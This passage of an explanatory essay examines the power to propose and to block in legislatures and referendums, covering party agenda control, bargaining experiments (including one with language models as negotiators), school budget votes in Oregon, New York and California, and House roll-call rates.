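Blocking hurts the member if this is greater than *x*. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives 2*x*² − 4*Lx* + *L*² > 0, which within the zone holds whenever

*x* < *L*(1 − 1/√2), or about 0.29*L*.

Status quos outside the zone make no difference, because they move to the floor median with or without party blocking.

In the nine-member chamber, the zone runs from 50 to 90, so *L* is 40 and majority-party members below about 61.7 lose. The average distances from policy are:

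| Member's ideal point | Without blocking | With blocking | Effect of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 and 40 (minority) | 40, 30, 20 and 10 | 60, 50, 40 and 30 | 20 worse for each |
| 50 | 0 | 20 | 20 worse |
| 60 | 10 | 12.5 | 2.5 worse |
| 70 | 20 | 10 | 10 better |
| 80 | 30 | 12.5 | 17.5 better |
| 90 | 40 | 20 | 20 better |

Six of the nine members would be better off without the gate, so on policy alone they would vote to abolish it. But three members of the majority party gain a total of 47.5 units from the gate, while the party's other two members lose only 22.5. If members can trade policy for other benefits, the three winners can compensate the two losers and still gain. The party then has the five votes it needs to keep the gate. The four minority members lose 80 units in all, but the party doesn't need their votes, so it doesn't have to compensate them.

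The 29 percent figure depends on the assumptions. If a member's loss grows with the square of distance, members lose in a third of the zone. If the blocked status quos are mostly close to the floor median, fewer members lose. Members' positions also differ between issues. Someone at 60 on half the issues and 80 on the other half gains 7.5 units on average from blocking, and so has good reason to stay in the partnership without being paid.

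The members who lose from party blocking would be hard to identify from their voting records. Carson and colleagues show that, under the cartel model, nobody between the floor median and the party median is ever rolled. Without party blocking, the member at 60 would lose whenever the floor moved a status quo between 50 and 70 down to 50. Blocking prevents those defeats, but it also preserves status quos between 70 and 90, which the member would prefer to see changed. On average, this harms the member more than avoiding the defeats helps.

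Jenkins and Monroe (2012), in *Buying Negative Agenda Control in the U.S. House*, put the losers in the 30 percent of the zone nearest the floor median, which matches the derivation. They then asked whether party leaders compensate these members. According to their summary for general readers, they examined contributions from majority-party leaders' campaign funds to members of their party over four Congresses, starting with 2001–02. Members who lost on policy received significantly more than others in the majority party, and those with larger losses received larger sums.

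A bargain would produce that last result, whereas we would expect something closer to the opposite if leaders simply rewarded loyalty. An electoral motive is harder to separate from a bargain. Centrists often hold closely fought seats, and leaders who want to keep their majority have reason to spend money there whether or not they need help with the agenda. Contributions are also only the most visible reward. Carson and colleagues mention local projects and procedural advantages among the benefits of belonging to the majority.

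The bargain quickly gets worse for the member at the floor median as the party moves away from the centre. If the distance between the floor median and the party median doubles, the party blocks changes to twice as many status quos, and the member's average loss on each one also doubles, so the total loss is four times as large. Jenkins and Monroe nevertheless expect the arrangement to last as long as leaders have plenty of money to hand out.

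## Laboratory tests of take-it-or-leave-it proposers

Laboratory experiments can test the setter model directly because experimenters fix the status quo and each participant's payoffs, and give one person the sole right to propose. Under these conditions, the model predicts an exact outcome.

Eavey and Miller (1983) used this method in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* to test whether a setter can impose an outcome on voters or has to bargain with them. In their strictest version, the setter made one offer, and if voters rejected it, a status quo that the experimenters had chosen in advance took effect. The setter knew everyone's payoffs, while voters knew only their own. In theory, the setter should have got the outcome it liked best among those a majority would accept, without losing a vote.

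Palfrey (2014) reports in *Experiments in Political Economy*, a survey of the field, that setters used their power. Groups tended to choose the median voter's favourite when anyone could propose, but outcomes moved towards what the setter wanted when only the setter could. Setters still offered the other members significantly more than the theory required. Eavey and Miller concluded that a monopoly on proposals lets its holder bargain with a voting body but not dictate to it.

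In another version, a setter who lost could make further offers, and the results were much the same. That fits the theory for policies along a single line, but Palfrey suspects a different cause. In both versions, participants could talk and bargain at length, so a persuasive setter or a stubborn group of voters could have swayed the result. Participants also had no chance to gain experience with the game. Setters may therefore have held back because they cared about fairness, feared losing the vote, or didn't yet understand how strong their position was.

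### One offer and three players

Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, ran a version that better separates these explanations. Three players divide a prize by majority vote after a single proposal. If the proposal fails, the proposer and one voter each get 5 percent of the prize, and the other voter gets 90 percent. The proposer should therefore offer 5 percent to the voter with the low fallback and nothing to the other, keeping 95 percent.

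Thirty-three students at Caltech and 57 at the University of California, Irvine, played this game 15 times in groups that changed each time. Over the last eight games, proposers whose offers passed kept an average of 70 percent at Caltech and 61 percent at Irvine. Groups rejected 23 percent of offers at Caltech and 16 percent at Irvine. Since everyone had already played seven games, inexperience is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

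Fear of rejection explains more. Agranov and colleagues' estimates from the votes imply that a low-fallback voter offered 10 percent, twice what rejection would bring, accepts only about 60 percent of the time at Caltech and half the time at Irvine. A proposer facing such voters earns most by asking for 76 percent at Caltech and 73 percent at Irvine. Proposers who sought only the low-fallback voter's support asked for 77 and 70 percent on average, so they weren't being especially generous. The clearest exceptions were proposers who gave something to both voters, as in 31 percent of offers at Irvine. The average such offer at Irvine earned about 73 percent of what the best proposal would have, so these proposers gave up money, whether out of fairness or by mistake.

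It is harder to explain why a voter would turn down 10 percent and take 5. Agranov and colleagues found that the inequality of an offer had no detectable effect on votes once they accounted for the voter's own share. Their conclusion that voters in this simple game did not care about fairness seems too strong. When one voter gets nothing, every point the other voter gains comes from the proposer, so that voter's share and the inequality of the offer always change together. A voter who resents a 90–10 split would therefore look almost the same in the data as one who just thinks 10 percent is too little.

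*Self-Interest, Inequality, and Entitlement in Majoritarian Decision-Making* (Diermeier and Gailmard 2006) also used three players and a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, but varied the proposer's fallback, the amount the proposer would receive if the offer failed. Everyone knew all three players' fallbacks. A purely self-interested voter with a fallback of $3 should accept $4 whether the proposer's fallback is $1 or $8. But participants responded strongly to changes in the fallbacks, as if these were a basic entitlement, even though they were assigned by chance. Self-interest, a preference for equal shares and a dislike of inequality each failed to fit the data in important respects. If Diermeier and Gailmard are right, voters treat the status quo both as what they will receive if the proposal fails and as a standard for what each person deserves.

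### When the right to propose changes hands

Most bargaining experiments follow a model by David Baron and John Ferejohn in which no player has a lasting monopoly on proposals. A proposer is drawn at random, a majority can accept the proposal, and the draw is repeated if it fails. With three equally placed players and no penalty for delay, each can expect a third of the prize if bargaining continues. The proposer should therefore offer a third to one voter, nothing to the other, and keep two-thirds.

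*The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2021) pooled the data from all majority-rule experiments on this model through 2018. The results broadly match the theory. Most groups agree without delay, the most common result is that a bare majority shares the prize, and proposers demand more than they offer others. Experience and communication bring results closer to the prediction. After a rejection, though, players retaliate against the failed proposer and that proposer's supporters, which the standard solution rules out. A proposer who expects retaliation has a selfish reason to ask for less.

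The shortfall can be large. In one of Agranov and colleagues' games, with up to three votes and a randomly chosen proposer each time, the model predicted that proposers at Irvine would keep 67 percent, but they kept 41. These students were more even-handed than the pooled results suggest, since 64 percent of their opening offers gave something to all three players. The model was also hardly better than a coin flip at predicting the proposer's choice of partner in Diermeier and Morton's *Experiments in Majoritarian Bargaining* (2005), which gave players unequal voting weights.

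A dislike of inequality doesn't obviously explain these results. Breitmoser and Tan (2017), in *Why should majority voting be unfair?*, point out that in theory this dislike makes voters worse off under majority rule. A voter who rejects an offer may get nothing in the next round while two others share the prize. The more a voter dislikes that prospect, the more reason they have to accept a poor offer now.

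The best evidence against a fixed taste for fairness comes from changing the length of the game. In Agranov and colleagues' two-vote game, suppose Ann proposes first, Ben proposes second, and Cara never proposes. If both proposals fail, Ann and Ben get 5 percent each and Cara gets 90. Cara's 90 percent gives her little bargaining power, because if Ann's proposal fails, Ben can win Ann's vote with 5 percent and leave Cara with nothing. Cara should therefore accept almost anything Ann offers. At Irvine, nearly two-thirds of the opening offers that included just one partner went to the player in Ben's position, who should have demanded a larger share than Cara.

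The results below include those from a three-vote game in which players learn each proposer's identity one round ahead and everyone gets nothing if all proposals fail. All figures are percentages.

| Maximum number of votes | Predicted share for first proposer | Share kept, Caltech | Share kept, Irvine | First offers rejected, Caltech | First offers rejected, Irvine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 70 | 61 | 23 | 16 |
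| Two | 100 | 60 | 50 | 27 | 32 |
| Three | 100 | 50 | 43 | 33 | 21 |

A simple preference for equal shares should not grow stronger in a longer game, but the longer game did make it harder for players to work out who was in a weak position. In the three-vote game, voters at both universities became less likely to accept unequal offers, and at Irvine voters in weak positions were no easier to win over than the others. When somebody else was due to propose next, the most profitable demand fell to 53 percent at Caltech and 51 percent at Irvine, so an equal split with one partner was close to the best selfish strategy.

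The theorem that a sole setter with enough rounds can get almost anything when several issues are at stake assumes that voters work backwards from the last vote. Many of these students failed to do so with only two or three votes. Loyalty may be another obstacle. Bottom, Eavey and Miller (1996), in *Getting to the Core*, studied groups with two agenda setters and two issues, and found that members would not join a coalition if it meant voting against the interests of earlier partners. Such a norm would hinder a setter who takes one voter's money with the help of two others and then needs one of those two to turn on the other.

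### Conveners who can block

Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, tested a chair's power in five-member committees choosing a point on a plane. If a committee failed to agree, it got a status quo that was bad for everyone. Under ordinary majority rule, committees ended up an average of only 2.2 units from the predicted point, (39, 68), which was one member's ideal. In other committees, only a "convener" could propose amendments, so the convener could block a vote on any option except the status quo.

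With a convener, the theory predicts that the outcome will fall somewhere on the line between (39, 68) and the convener's ideal point. Once the committee is on that line, the convener will block any move away from the convener's ideal, and a majority will vote down any move towards it. In eight committees, the convener's ideal was 131 units from the majority's choice. Their outcomes were, on average, about 50 units from the majority's choice and about 5 units from the line. In five other committees, the convener's ideal was only 47 units from the majority's choice, and the average outcome was about 10 units from that choice.

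Conveners moved the outcome between a fifth and two-fifths of the way to their own ideal. A setter with a single final offer should have moved it all the way, because every member preferred either convener's ideal to the status quo. One likely reason they fell short is that deadlock would have hurt the convener too, so a threat to block everything was not believable. The experiment doesn't isolate the power of a pure gatekeeper, because the convener also controlled proposals.

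Fairness could still matter in such committees. Palfrey recounts that the theory predicted the outcome well in an earlier convener experiment by Mark Isaac and Charles Plott, but that outcome also gave everyone a reasonable payoff. Eavey and Miller designed a follow-up in which the predicted and fair outcomes differed, and committees chose the fair one eight times out of ten. Stephen Salant and Eban Goodstein later offered an explanation that does not depend on fairness. If members ignore gains below a certain size, both outcomes are stable because too few members would gain enough from leaving either one.

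### Language models as proposers and voters

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Fuad Ali (2026) had three copies of a language model each represent a group and told them to get the best payoff for their own group. One copy chose the only proposal, and all three then voted. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played 12 games with conflicting interests twice under each voting rule. Of the 24 proposals under majority rule, 15 passed, each at one group's expense. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited all three groups.

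The main experiment used Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight Chinese model, and required a unanimous vote to pass a plan. In one game, the three groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points if the vote failed. The proposer could have offered a plan worth 57, 47 and 50, which was better for everyone, but it offered 77, 33 and 71, and the group that would have received 33 voted no. The proposer offered a plan that benefited everyone in 6 of 60 games, and in 31 of 60 when it was also shown how many groups would gain from each plan. Voters accepted all of these plans and rejected the rest, so 90 percent of proposals failed without the count and 48 percent failed with it.

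The human proposers in the one-vote game asked for about as much as voters would accept, while Qwen usually asked for more. The experiment provides little evidence about fairness, because the instructions told the models to pursue their own group's payoff. It also doesn't show that the count helped the proposer reason about votes, since choosing any plan marked "3" would have worked equally well. It does show that voting records can mislead. In all 60 games, the group at risk had asked for a plan that would have benefited everyone, but Ali notes that the ballots alone would show only that this group blocked the deal.

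### From small groups to legislatures and boards

Experimenters assign the right to propose at random and know what everyone wants, so they can be confident that the right itself causes proposers to do better. They can be much less sure how large the advantage is outside the laboratory, because dividing money among three students differs from choosing a school budget, where voters have ideal points and a median voter exists. The students also had no constituents or party to answer to, and little reason to care what their partners thought of them afterwards.

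A board resembles the older experiments more closely. Its members know one another, argue before they vote and will meet again, so haggling and retaliation probably restrain a proposer more than they would among strangers. Adding a second proposer may not be enough to restrain the first. In *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, Eavey (1987) studied rival proposers in three-person committees and concluded that duplicating the role was insufficient.

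Legislators and board members may also rely on the proposer for information. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2016) tested Gilligan and Krehbiel's theory with two committees that advised a legislature, under both open and closed rules. Advice improved decisions even when the committees' interests conflicted with the legislature's, although committees with more extreme preferences conveyed less information.

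In a referendum, thousands of residents can't bargain with the setter, and many know little about the proposal. Lupia (1994) studied voters who saw neither the setter's ideal point nor the proposed policy. They knew that making a proposal cost the setter something, so a setter who made one presumably had a good deal to gain. According to Palfrey, the voters often drew the right conclusion from that fact alone.

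## School budget votes as a test of proposer power

Much of the evidence on the setter model from outside the laboratory comes from school budget votes in Oregon, where the legally fixed status quo, or reversion, differed across districts.

### Why Oregon fits the model

School officials in Oregon proposed a budget and residents voted yes or no. If residents voted no, the district received only its reversion, which was mainly state aid plus the district's "tax base", the property tax it could collect without a vote. The constitution set the tax base by a rule from 1916, so officials couldn't lower it in a particular year to frighten voters. The tax base could grow by six percent a year, a limit that a later petition, the State of Oregon's *Constitutionally Creates New School Tax Bases, Changes Levy Growth Limit*, proposed to replace.

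Reversions varied widely among districts. Portland's was so high that its school board usually held no vote, according to Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*. At the other extreme, Education Week (1989) reported that 100 of the state's 303 districts had no tax base and had to ask voters for a levy every year. If voters kept refusing, the schools could close, which happened nine times between 1976 and 1987, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*.

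### How much a threatened closure was worth

Suppose residents of two districts want the same level of school spending, but a "no" vote would close the schools in only one of them. The setter model predicts a larger budget in that district. If officials gave the median voter what they wanted, the threat of closure would make no difference to the budget.

Ladha and colleagues looked for this difference in 111 districts that voted on budgets for 1971–72. They used a typical household's income, the tax it would pay for each extra dollar per pupil, and the number of pupils per family to estimate how much it would want to spend. They then examined how proposals varied with the reversion. They estimated how low a reversion had to be to threaten closure, about $211 per pupil, from the data rather than assuming it.

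Proposals were about 14 percent higher in districts just below the threshold than in otherwise similar districts just above it, with a range of roughly 4 to 25 percent based on the standard error. Romer and Rosenthal had already used Oregon data to test the median voter model in *Median Voters or Budget Maximizers* (1982). According to Ladha and colleagues, an equation that included the reversion explained spending significantly better than the standard median voter equation.

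They also estimated that, above the threshold, a 10 percent higher reversion went with a budget nearly 2 percent higher. This fits the simplest setter model badly, because a setter who knows exactly what voters will accept should propose less as the reversion rises. Uncertain turnout might explain the result, or residents who liked school spending may have voted for larger tax bases in the past. In the second case, the 14 percent figure would understate the value of the threat. The figure would be too high if districts with small tax bases had unusually high costs that the estimates missed.

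The vote counts provide a separate test. A board that wants the largest possible budget will raise its proposal until only about half the voters approve. The result should then be close to 50 percent whatever residents earn, because the board has already taken their incomes into account. In Oregon the typical first vote was 53.5 percent in favour, and district characteristics did not directly explain differences in the results. Ladha and colleagues estimated spending and votes together, which also let them calculate the effect of a board misjudging its voters. They calculated that a proposal $50 per pupil too high would cut the expected "yes" vote from 53.5 to 44.6 percent.

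### Voters who overlooked state aid

Oregon's school boards also seem to have benefited from voters' ignorance of state aid. The aid averaged $229 per pupil, but Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters behaved as if they knew about less than 3 percent of it, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Suppose residents will approve at most $700 in total spending per pupil. If they know about $229 in aid, the board can ask for only $471 in local taxes, but if they overlook the aid, it can ask for $700 and spend $929. Ladha and colleagues' estimates imply that each dollar of aid raised spending by a dollar without reducing local taxes. On average, this raised proposals by about 30 percent. Economists call the tendency of grants to increase public spending rather than lower local taxes the "flypaper effect".

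Voters who overlook aid also find the threat of closure more convincing. If a district could raise $150 per pupil locally and received $229 in aid, it would have $379 after a "no" vote. Voters who forgot the aid would see only $150, well below the threshold. Ladha and colleagues calculated that nearly every district would have been above the threshold if voters had known about the aid. In many districts, voters' ignorance of the aid therefore also added the 14 percent.

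The evidence that voters overlook state aid has held up less well than the evidence for the threat of closure. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986. They found that large districts used state aid to replace local taxes almost dollar for dollar, which would be surprising if voters didn't know the aid existed. Yet those districts also used low reversions to get more than the median voter wanted. Romer and colleagues generally found no flypaper effect in New York.

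### What boards did after a defeat

Of the 111 Oregon districts, 69 passed a budget at the first vote, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. Romer and Rosenthal's theory of declining proposals predicts that boards will ask for less after each defeat. But of the 42 boards that lost the first vote, 16 proposed the same amount again and 3 asked for slightly more. Only 10 cut their proposal by more than 2 percent.

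Ladha and colleagues found no clear evidence that boards learned from the margin of defeat or had planned to lower their proposals, but with only 42 second votes and 17 third votes, they could easily have missed a modest effect. They suggest that the electorate may have changed instead. In a Michigan district they cite, voters rejected a budget and then passed an identical one after more women with school-age children turned out. In some Oregon districts, the number of "no" votes fell even though turnout rose substantially, perhaps because some opponents switched sides as closure came nearer. A board that expects such shifts in its favor has little reason to lower its proposal.

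From 1980 to 1983, a period of abrupt changes in Oregon's election rules, school boards could put two budget proposals to voters at once. *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting* uses these elections to test the predictions that boards should offer only one proposal and that a second proposal will meet more opposition than the first. For example, if the second proposal adds money to the first, anyone who wants the larger total also prefers the smaller one to the reversion, but some supporters of the smaller budget will oppose the addition. A board that only wanted to learn residents' preferences might welcome two proposals, because the second result would give it more information.

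### Large and small districts in New York

In New York, rejecting a budget had milder consequences. A district could adopt a "contingency" budget that covered salaries and other ordinary expenses, although it might have to cut activities such as interscholastic sports. Romer and colleagues studied 544 districts outside the cities in 1975–76. They found no important difference in spending between districts on contingency budgets and the rest, but votes differed a great deal with the size of the district:

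| Pupils in district | Number of districts | Average "yes" share, first vote | Districts losing first vote | Average "yes" share, second vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3,000 | 362 | 63.9% | 21% | 51.4% |
| 3,000 to 6,000 | 111 | 55.0% | 31% | 50.8% |
| Over 6,000 | 71 | 49.9% | 46% | 48.1% |

Suppose residents' ideal budgets are spread evenly from 20 to 80, and the reversion is 30. A board that proposes the median voter's ideal of 50 wins two-thirds of the vote, because everyone with an ideal above 40 prefers 50 to 30. A board that wants the largest budget it can pass proposes 70 and wins only half the vote. By this reasoning, the large districts in the table look more like budget maximisers than the small ones.

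Residents of large districts may also disagree more. If ideal budgets ranged from 0 to 100 instead, the same proposal of 50 would win only 60 percent. Romer and colleagues couldn't fully separate the two explanations, but they judged that size affected votes mainly because preferences were more varied in larger districts. But variety alone could bring the average vote down to 50 percent only if the reversion were very close to what the median voter wanted.

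The second votes are harder to reconcile with the idea that boards were trying to please the median voter. After misjudging its voters once, such a board should be able to correct the proposal and win comfortably. Instead, the average second vote was close to 50 percent in districts of every size. Ehrenberg, Ehrenberg and colleagues found in *Why Do School District Budget Referenda Fail?*, also in New York, that a defeat in one year did not affect the likelihood of a defeat in the next.

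### When Oregon took the threat away

Comparisons between districts cannot rule out that those with low reversions differed in some other way. In 1987, however, Oregon changed the reversion statewide. According to Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*, 56 percent of voters on May 19 approved a measure that let school districts levy property taxes up to the last amount voters had approved. Oregonians called it the "safety net".

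Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, used this change to test the setter model again. Before 1987 the reversion was often zero or very low, while from 1987 to 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran and colleagues found that the safety net "sharply limited" boards' power to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the reversion. This is the strongest evidence for the setter model from school budgets, because the reversion changed within the same districts under a rule that individual boards had not chosen.

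The model predicts that budgets would fall gradually, in real terms, towards what the median voter wanted. Suppose that voter's ideal is 50 and the old reversion was zero, so a budget-maximising board had won 100. Under the safety net, the new reversion is also 100. Voters will reject any increase but can't force a cut, so the board keeps its earlier gains. If costs rise by 5 percent a year, the frozen budget will buy about 14 percent less after three years. The board can't win another increase until the budget's real value falls below 50.

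Events in the first months fit this prediction. The Christian Science Monitor reported that 37 of Oregon's 304 districts were relying on the safety net by late September 1987. In the 1971–72 sample, by contrast, every board that lost a first vote had eventually passed a budget. Voters in Hillsboro rejected a $2.5 million levy even though rejecting it meant cutting 50 teachers and all sports. Critics began to call the measure a "safety noose". The superintendent in Gresham complained that the measure gave communities "a false sense of security". Gresham had used other money to keep its levy down the year before, so the last approved levy was too small to maintain its programmes.

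These defeats have other possible causes. Oregon's economy was sluggish, and opposition to higher school taxes had been growing before the rule changed. Boards also had less reason to keep calling votes once a defeat no longer closed the schools. These influences are hard to rule out because the rule changed statewide, although districts whose tax bases already covered most of their costs provide a useful comparison.

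Corcoran and colleagues' summary gives the direction of the effect but no percentage. The 1971–72 estimates provide a rough guide. If the threat of closure raised budgets by 14 percent, removing it would eventually lower them by about an eighth. But this inference rests on differences between districts, and the actual effect from 1987 to 1990 could have been quite different, especially since the safety net preserved past gains.

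In theory, many taxpayers would benefit from letting the board collect some money without a vote. Yet Oregonians rejected a similar rule by 69 percent to 31 in 1977, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 1, Elections for School District Levies Amendment (May 1977)*. The measure would have limited boards to two levy votes a year unless residents petitioned for more, and let them collect roughly the previous year's levy after two defeats. In 1989, voters also rejected a plan to give districts new, larger tax bases, by 59 percent to 41, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)*. Voters may not have seen that a higher reversion would improve their bargaining position, or may have cared more about keeping the right to refuse a tax. From July 1991, a new property tax limit capped what they could approve for schools.

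### Fewer votes needed in California

A setter's power also depends on how many votes a proposal needs. Romer and colleagues used their New York estimates to simulate replacing a simple majority with a two-thirds requirement and found that average spending would fall by about 9 percent. In November 2000, by contrast, California voters passed Proposition 39, which lowered the approval needed for school construction bonds from two-thirds to 55 percent. Districts repay these bonds through property taxes.

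Grosz and Milton (2022), in *Relaxing Electoral Constraints in Local Education Funding*, compared school and community college districts with cities and counties, whose thresholds did not change. Their data cover more than 4,000 local votes from 1995 to 2016. School districts became no more likely to propose a bond, but the amount they proposed per resident rose by 59 percent relative to other local governments. Support for their proposals fell by 7 to 8 percentage points, less than the 11.7-point fall in the threshold. The amount voters approved more than doubled. Boards apparently used the lower threshold both to ask for more money and to make winning more likely.

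In Grosz and Milton's model, a change in the threshold affects the size of proposals only if officials want to spend more than voters do. They therefore interpret the larger proposals as evidence of disagreement. But their model gives all voters the same underlying ideal, and the inference is weaker if ideals differ. The table shows the outcomes when residents' ideals are spread evenly from 0 to 100:

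| Reversion | What the board wants | Outcome with two-thirds needed | Outcome with 55% needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | As much as possible | 67 | 90 |
| 0 | The median voter's 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | As much as possible | 40 | 50 |
| 40 | The median voter's 50 | 40 | 50 |

When the reversion budget is 40, the two boards behave identically. Under a two-thirds rule, even a board that shares the median voter's preference cannot get the budget it wants. Boards proposed larger budgets after 2000, which shows that the old rule had constrained them, but some of them may have been trying to serve the median voter.

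Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2025), in *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending*, studied both the size of school bonds and what they paid for. They estimated a setter model from 7,511 bond votes in eight states and found that voters preferred additional capacity, such as classrooms, while districts preferred upgrades, such as athletic facilities. In their simulation, keeping California's two-thirds rule would have substantially reduced investment but changed the mix of projects only slightly. Student achievement would have grown 19 percent less, while house prices would have grown about as much as they actually did. A setter who obtains more spending than voters would have chosen therefore does not necessarily waste the money.

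Milyo (2025), commenting on that work, pointed to other changes that could have affected the California results. To use the 55 percent threshold, districts had to hold the vote at a regular or statewide election, publish a list of projects, accept audits and limit the tax rate. These conditions could have changed who voted or how much voters trusted the proposal. The state also subsidised school buildings through large bond issues, including $10 billion approved in 2006. When Grosz and Milton excluded data from 2006 on, they still found a large rise in approved funding, but the rise in proposals was smaller and less certain.

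Voters may also pay less attention to the details than the setter model assumes. Milyo suggests they rely on endorsements and their trust in local government. *Is the Median Voter Decisive?* used California's two referendums on lowering the threshold and found that the decisive voter's income was below the median. An estimate based on the median household could therefore be wrong about what voters wanted, even where the board had no special power.

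### From school boards to legislatures

Legislators can often amend a proposal, trade votes or punish the proposer later, while residents at a referendum can do little except vote no. Legislators also have staff to tell them what will happen if a bill fails. The Oregon estimates therefore probably overstate what a committee could gain in a legislature where members can offer alternatives. The gain also depends on the reversion. When Congress keeps agencies running at last year's rate, its members are in much the same position as Oregon voters under the safety net.

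As with vetoes, success rates are a poor measure of a setter's power. In the 1971–72 sample, where a defeat could close the schools, 62 percent of budgets passed on the first vote. In May 2026, a similar share of local tax measures in Oregon, 42 of 66 or 64 percent, appeared to be passing, according to OPB's *Despite hearty rejection of gas tax, Oregonians are far from sour on* (2026). Those measures covered libraries and fire services as well as schools, and defeats left funding gaps.

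School budget votes mostly test the power to make a proposal, but they also provide some evidence on the power to withhold one. Romer and colleagues report that Oregon districts that held no referendum spent, as a group, more than 99 percent of their reversions. Residents who preferred a smaller budget had no chance to vote for one, so the election records can't show whether they were a majority.

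## What roll-call records show about majority-party blocking

A bill that leaders keep off the floor never gets a roll-call vote, so researchers look for signs of blocking in the votes that take place. They most often use the roll rate, the share of passed bills that most of a party's members voted against. The cartel agenda model predicts a roll rate of zero for the majority party.

### A century of final-passage votes

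Cox and McCubbins tested this prediction on House final-passage votes from 1877 to 1998. According to Carson and colleagues' summary, the majority party was almost never rolled.

Rolls of the minority are more common but still exceptional. LegBranch's *Congress May Be More Bipartisan Than You Think* found that, on average, fewer than 15 percent of the bills that became law passed the House over the opposition of most minority members. That share exceeded 25 percent in only a handful of Congresses. Even on landmark laws, an average of more than 65 percent of minority members voted yes. The count covers only bills that also got through the Senate and past the president, so it leaves out many of the House's most partisan bills.

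These rates are far below the two-thirds that the cartel model predicted for the minority in the nine-member chamber. Every bill in that example divided the members, whereas the real House passes many bills that hardly anyone opposes. Such bills lower both parties' roll rates but are not evidence of who controls the agenda.

Cox and McCubbins also classified bills by the direction they would move policy, counting a bill supported mainly by the left, for example, as a leftward move. Notes on Wikisum quote their finding that the share of bills moving policy towards the majority party rose abruptly when the House adopted the rules of Speaker Thomas Reed, who had said in 1880 that the best system was "to have one party govern and the other party watch". The share rose abruptly again when the House readopted the rules in 1894. From then on, more than 80 percent of the bills that reached a final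 vote in a typical Congress moved policy in the majority's direction.

The timing suggests that procedure mattered, but not necessarily that the majority was blocking more. Before Reed's rules, the minority could obstruct the majority's bills. Removing that power would increase the share of bills that favoured the majority even if the majority blocked as much as before. The 80 percent figure therefore reflects both the majority's ability to get its own bills to a vote and its ability to stop others.

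### How often would chance produce a roll?

A low majority roll rate is evidence of blocking only if the rate would be higher without it. Suppose a chamber has three majority-party members, A, B and C, and two minority-party members, D and E. A bill needs at least three yes votes to pass. Sixteen different coalitions can pass a bill: ten with three members, five with four, and one with all five.

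A bill rolls the majority party if it passes even though at least two of A, B and C vote no. This requires yes votes from D, E and the remaining majority member, so the only coalitions that can do it are A, D and E; B, D and E; and C, D and E. If all 16 winning coalitions are equally likely, the majority party's roll rate is 3 in 16, or about 19 percent. A majority party with no control over the agenda would therefore avoid a roll on about 81 percent of the bills that pass.

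In *Parties, agendas, and roll rates*, Patterson and Schwartz worked out how to count all the possible rolls in a chamber as large as the House. They concluded that the observed roll rates are about what chance would produce, with or without several natural constraints.

How often a majority party would be rolled by chance depends heavily on how chance is defined. In a House divided 235 to 200, if every member voted and every winning coalition were equally likely, each party would be rolled on nearly a quarter of the bills that passed, far more often than the real House majority is. But most of these hypothetical coalitions are close to a bare majority, and real ones are much larger. In Clinton's data for 1967 to 2000, the average winning coalition in each Congress had between 302 and 332 members, even with unanimous votes excluded.

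Coalitions of that size rarely leave enough opponents to roll the larger party. A majority party with 235 members is rolled only if at least 118 of them vote no, so the bill can have at most 317 supporters. For a minority party with 200 members, 101 opponents are enough, and the bill can have as many as 334 supporters. A bill that passes by 325 votes to 110 can therefore roll the minority but not the majority, whoever set the agenda. Accounting for the size of real coalitions makes the chance objection much stronger.

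### Preferences without party power

Members don't vote at random, so a better baseline would include their preferences. *Partisan Roll Rates in a Nonpartisan Legislature* (Krehbiel 2007) builds one in which members vote according to their own preferences, with some random variation, and party labels have no effect. Compared with this baseline, roll rates overstate party influence and exaggerate the majority's influence relative to the minority's. Krehbiel found that House data were consistent with the nonpartisan model.

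The majority party may still block bills. If models with and without blocking both predict few majority rolls, finding few rolls cannot show which model is right.

A constant right to block also cannot by itself explain why the majority roll rate rises and falls. In the New Hampshire House, Shor and Kistner report a rate of 4.5 percent under Republicans, 0.9 percent under Democrats in 2013–14, and 20 percent after Republicans returned to power. Something else must have changed, such as members' preferences, the policies under discussion or leaders' willingness to use their powers.

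Cox and McCubbins argue that a divided majority party can block bills as well as a united one. If so, a divided party should pass fewer bills but not be rolled much more often. A roll rate of 20 percent is hard to reconcile with this unless the leaders deliberately let through bills that most of the party opposes.

Patterson and Schwartz argue that a roll isn't necessarily a lapse in agenda control, because a majority party can sometimes set the agenda to produce one deliberately. For example, most members of the majority party may want the debt limit to rise but would rather not vote for it. Their leaders can schedule the bill, let the minority supply most of the votes, and allow their own members to vote no. If the bill passes with most of the majority party opposed, the record will show a roll, even though the party got the outcome it wanted.

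### When the parties changed places

The 1994 congressional election helps separate the effect of majority status from that of preferences. Republicans gained 52 seats and won control of the House for the first time in forty years. Carson and colleagues compared how often individual members of each party voted against successful measures before and after the change. They controlled for each member's distance from the floor median. If only preferences matter and status quos are spread evenly, that distance should account for the whole pattern.

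Their estimates for a typical member of each party are:

| Type of vote | Republicans before | Republicans after | Democrats before | Democrats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special rules | 61% | 3% | 6% | 59% |
| Final passage | 34% | 10% | 9% | 25% |
| Conference reports | 31% | 13% | 12% | 17% |

The changes are largest on special rules, where members vote almost entirely along party lines. The majority party's control of procedure is therefore much easier to see than any advantage it has in votes on policy, though the change on final passage is also substantial.

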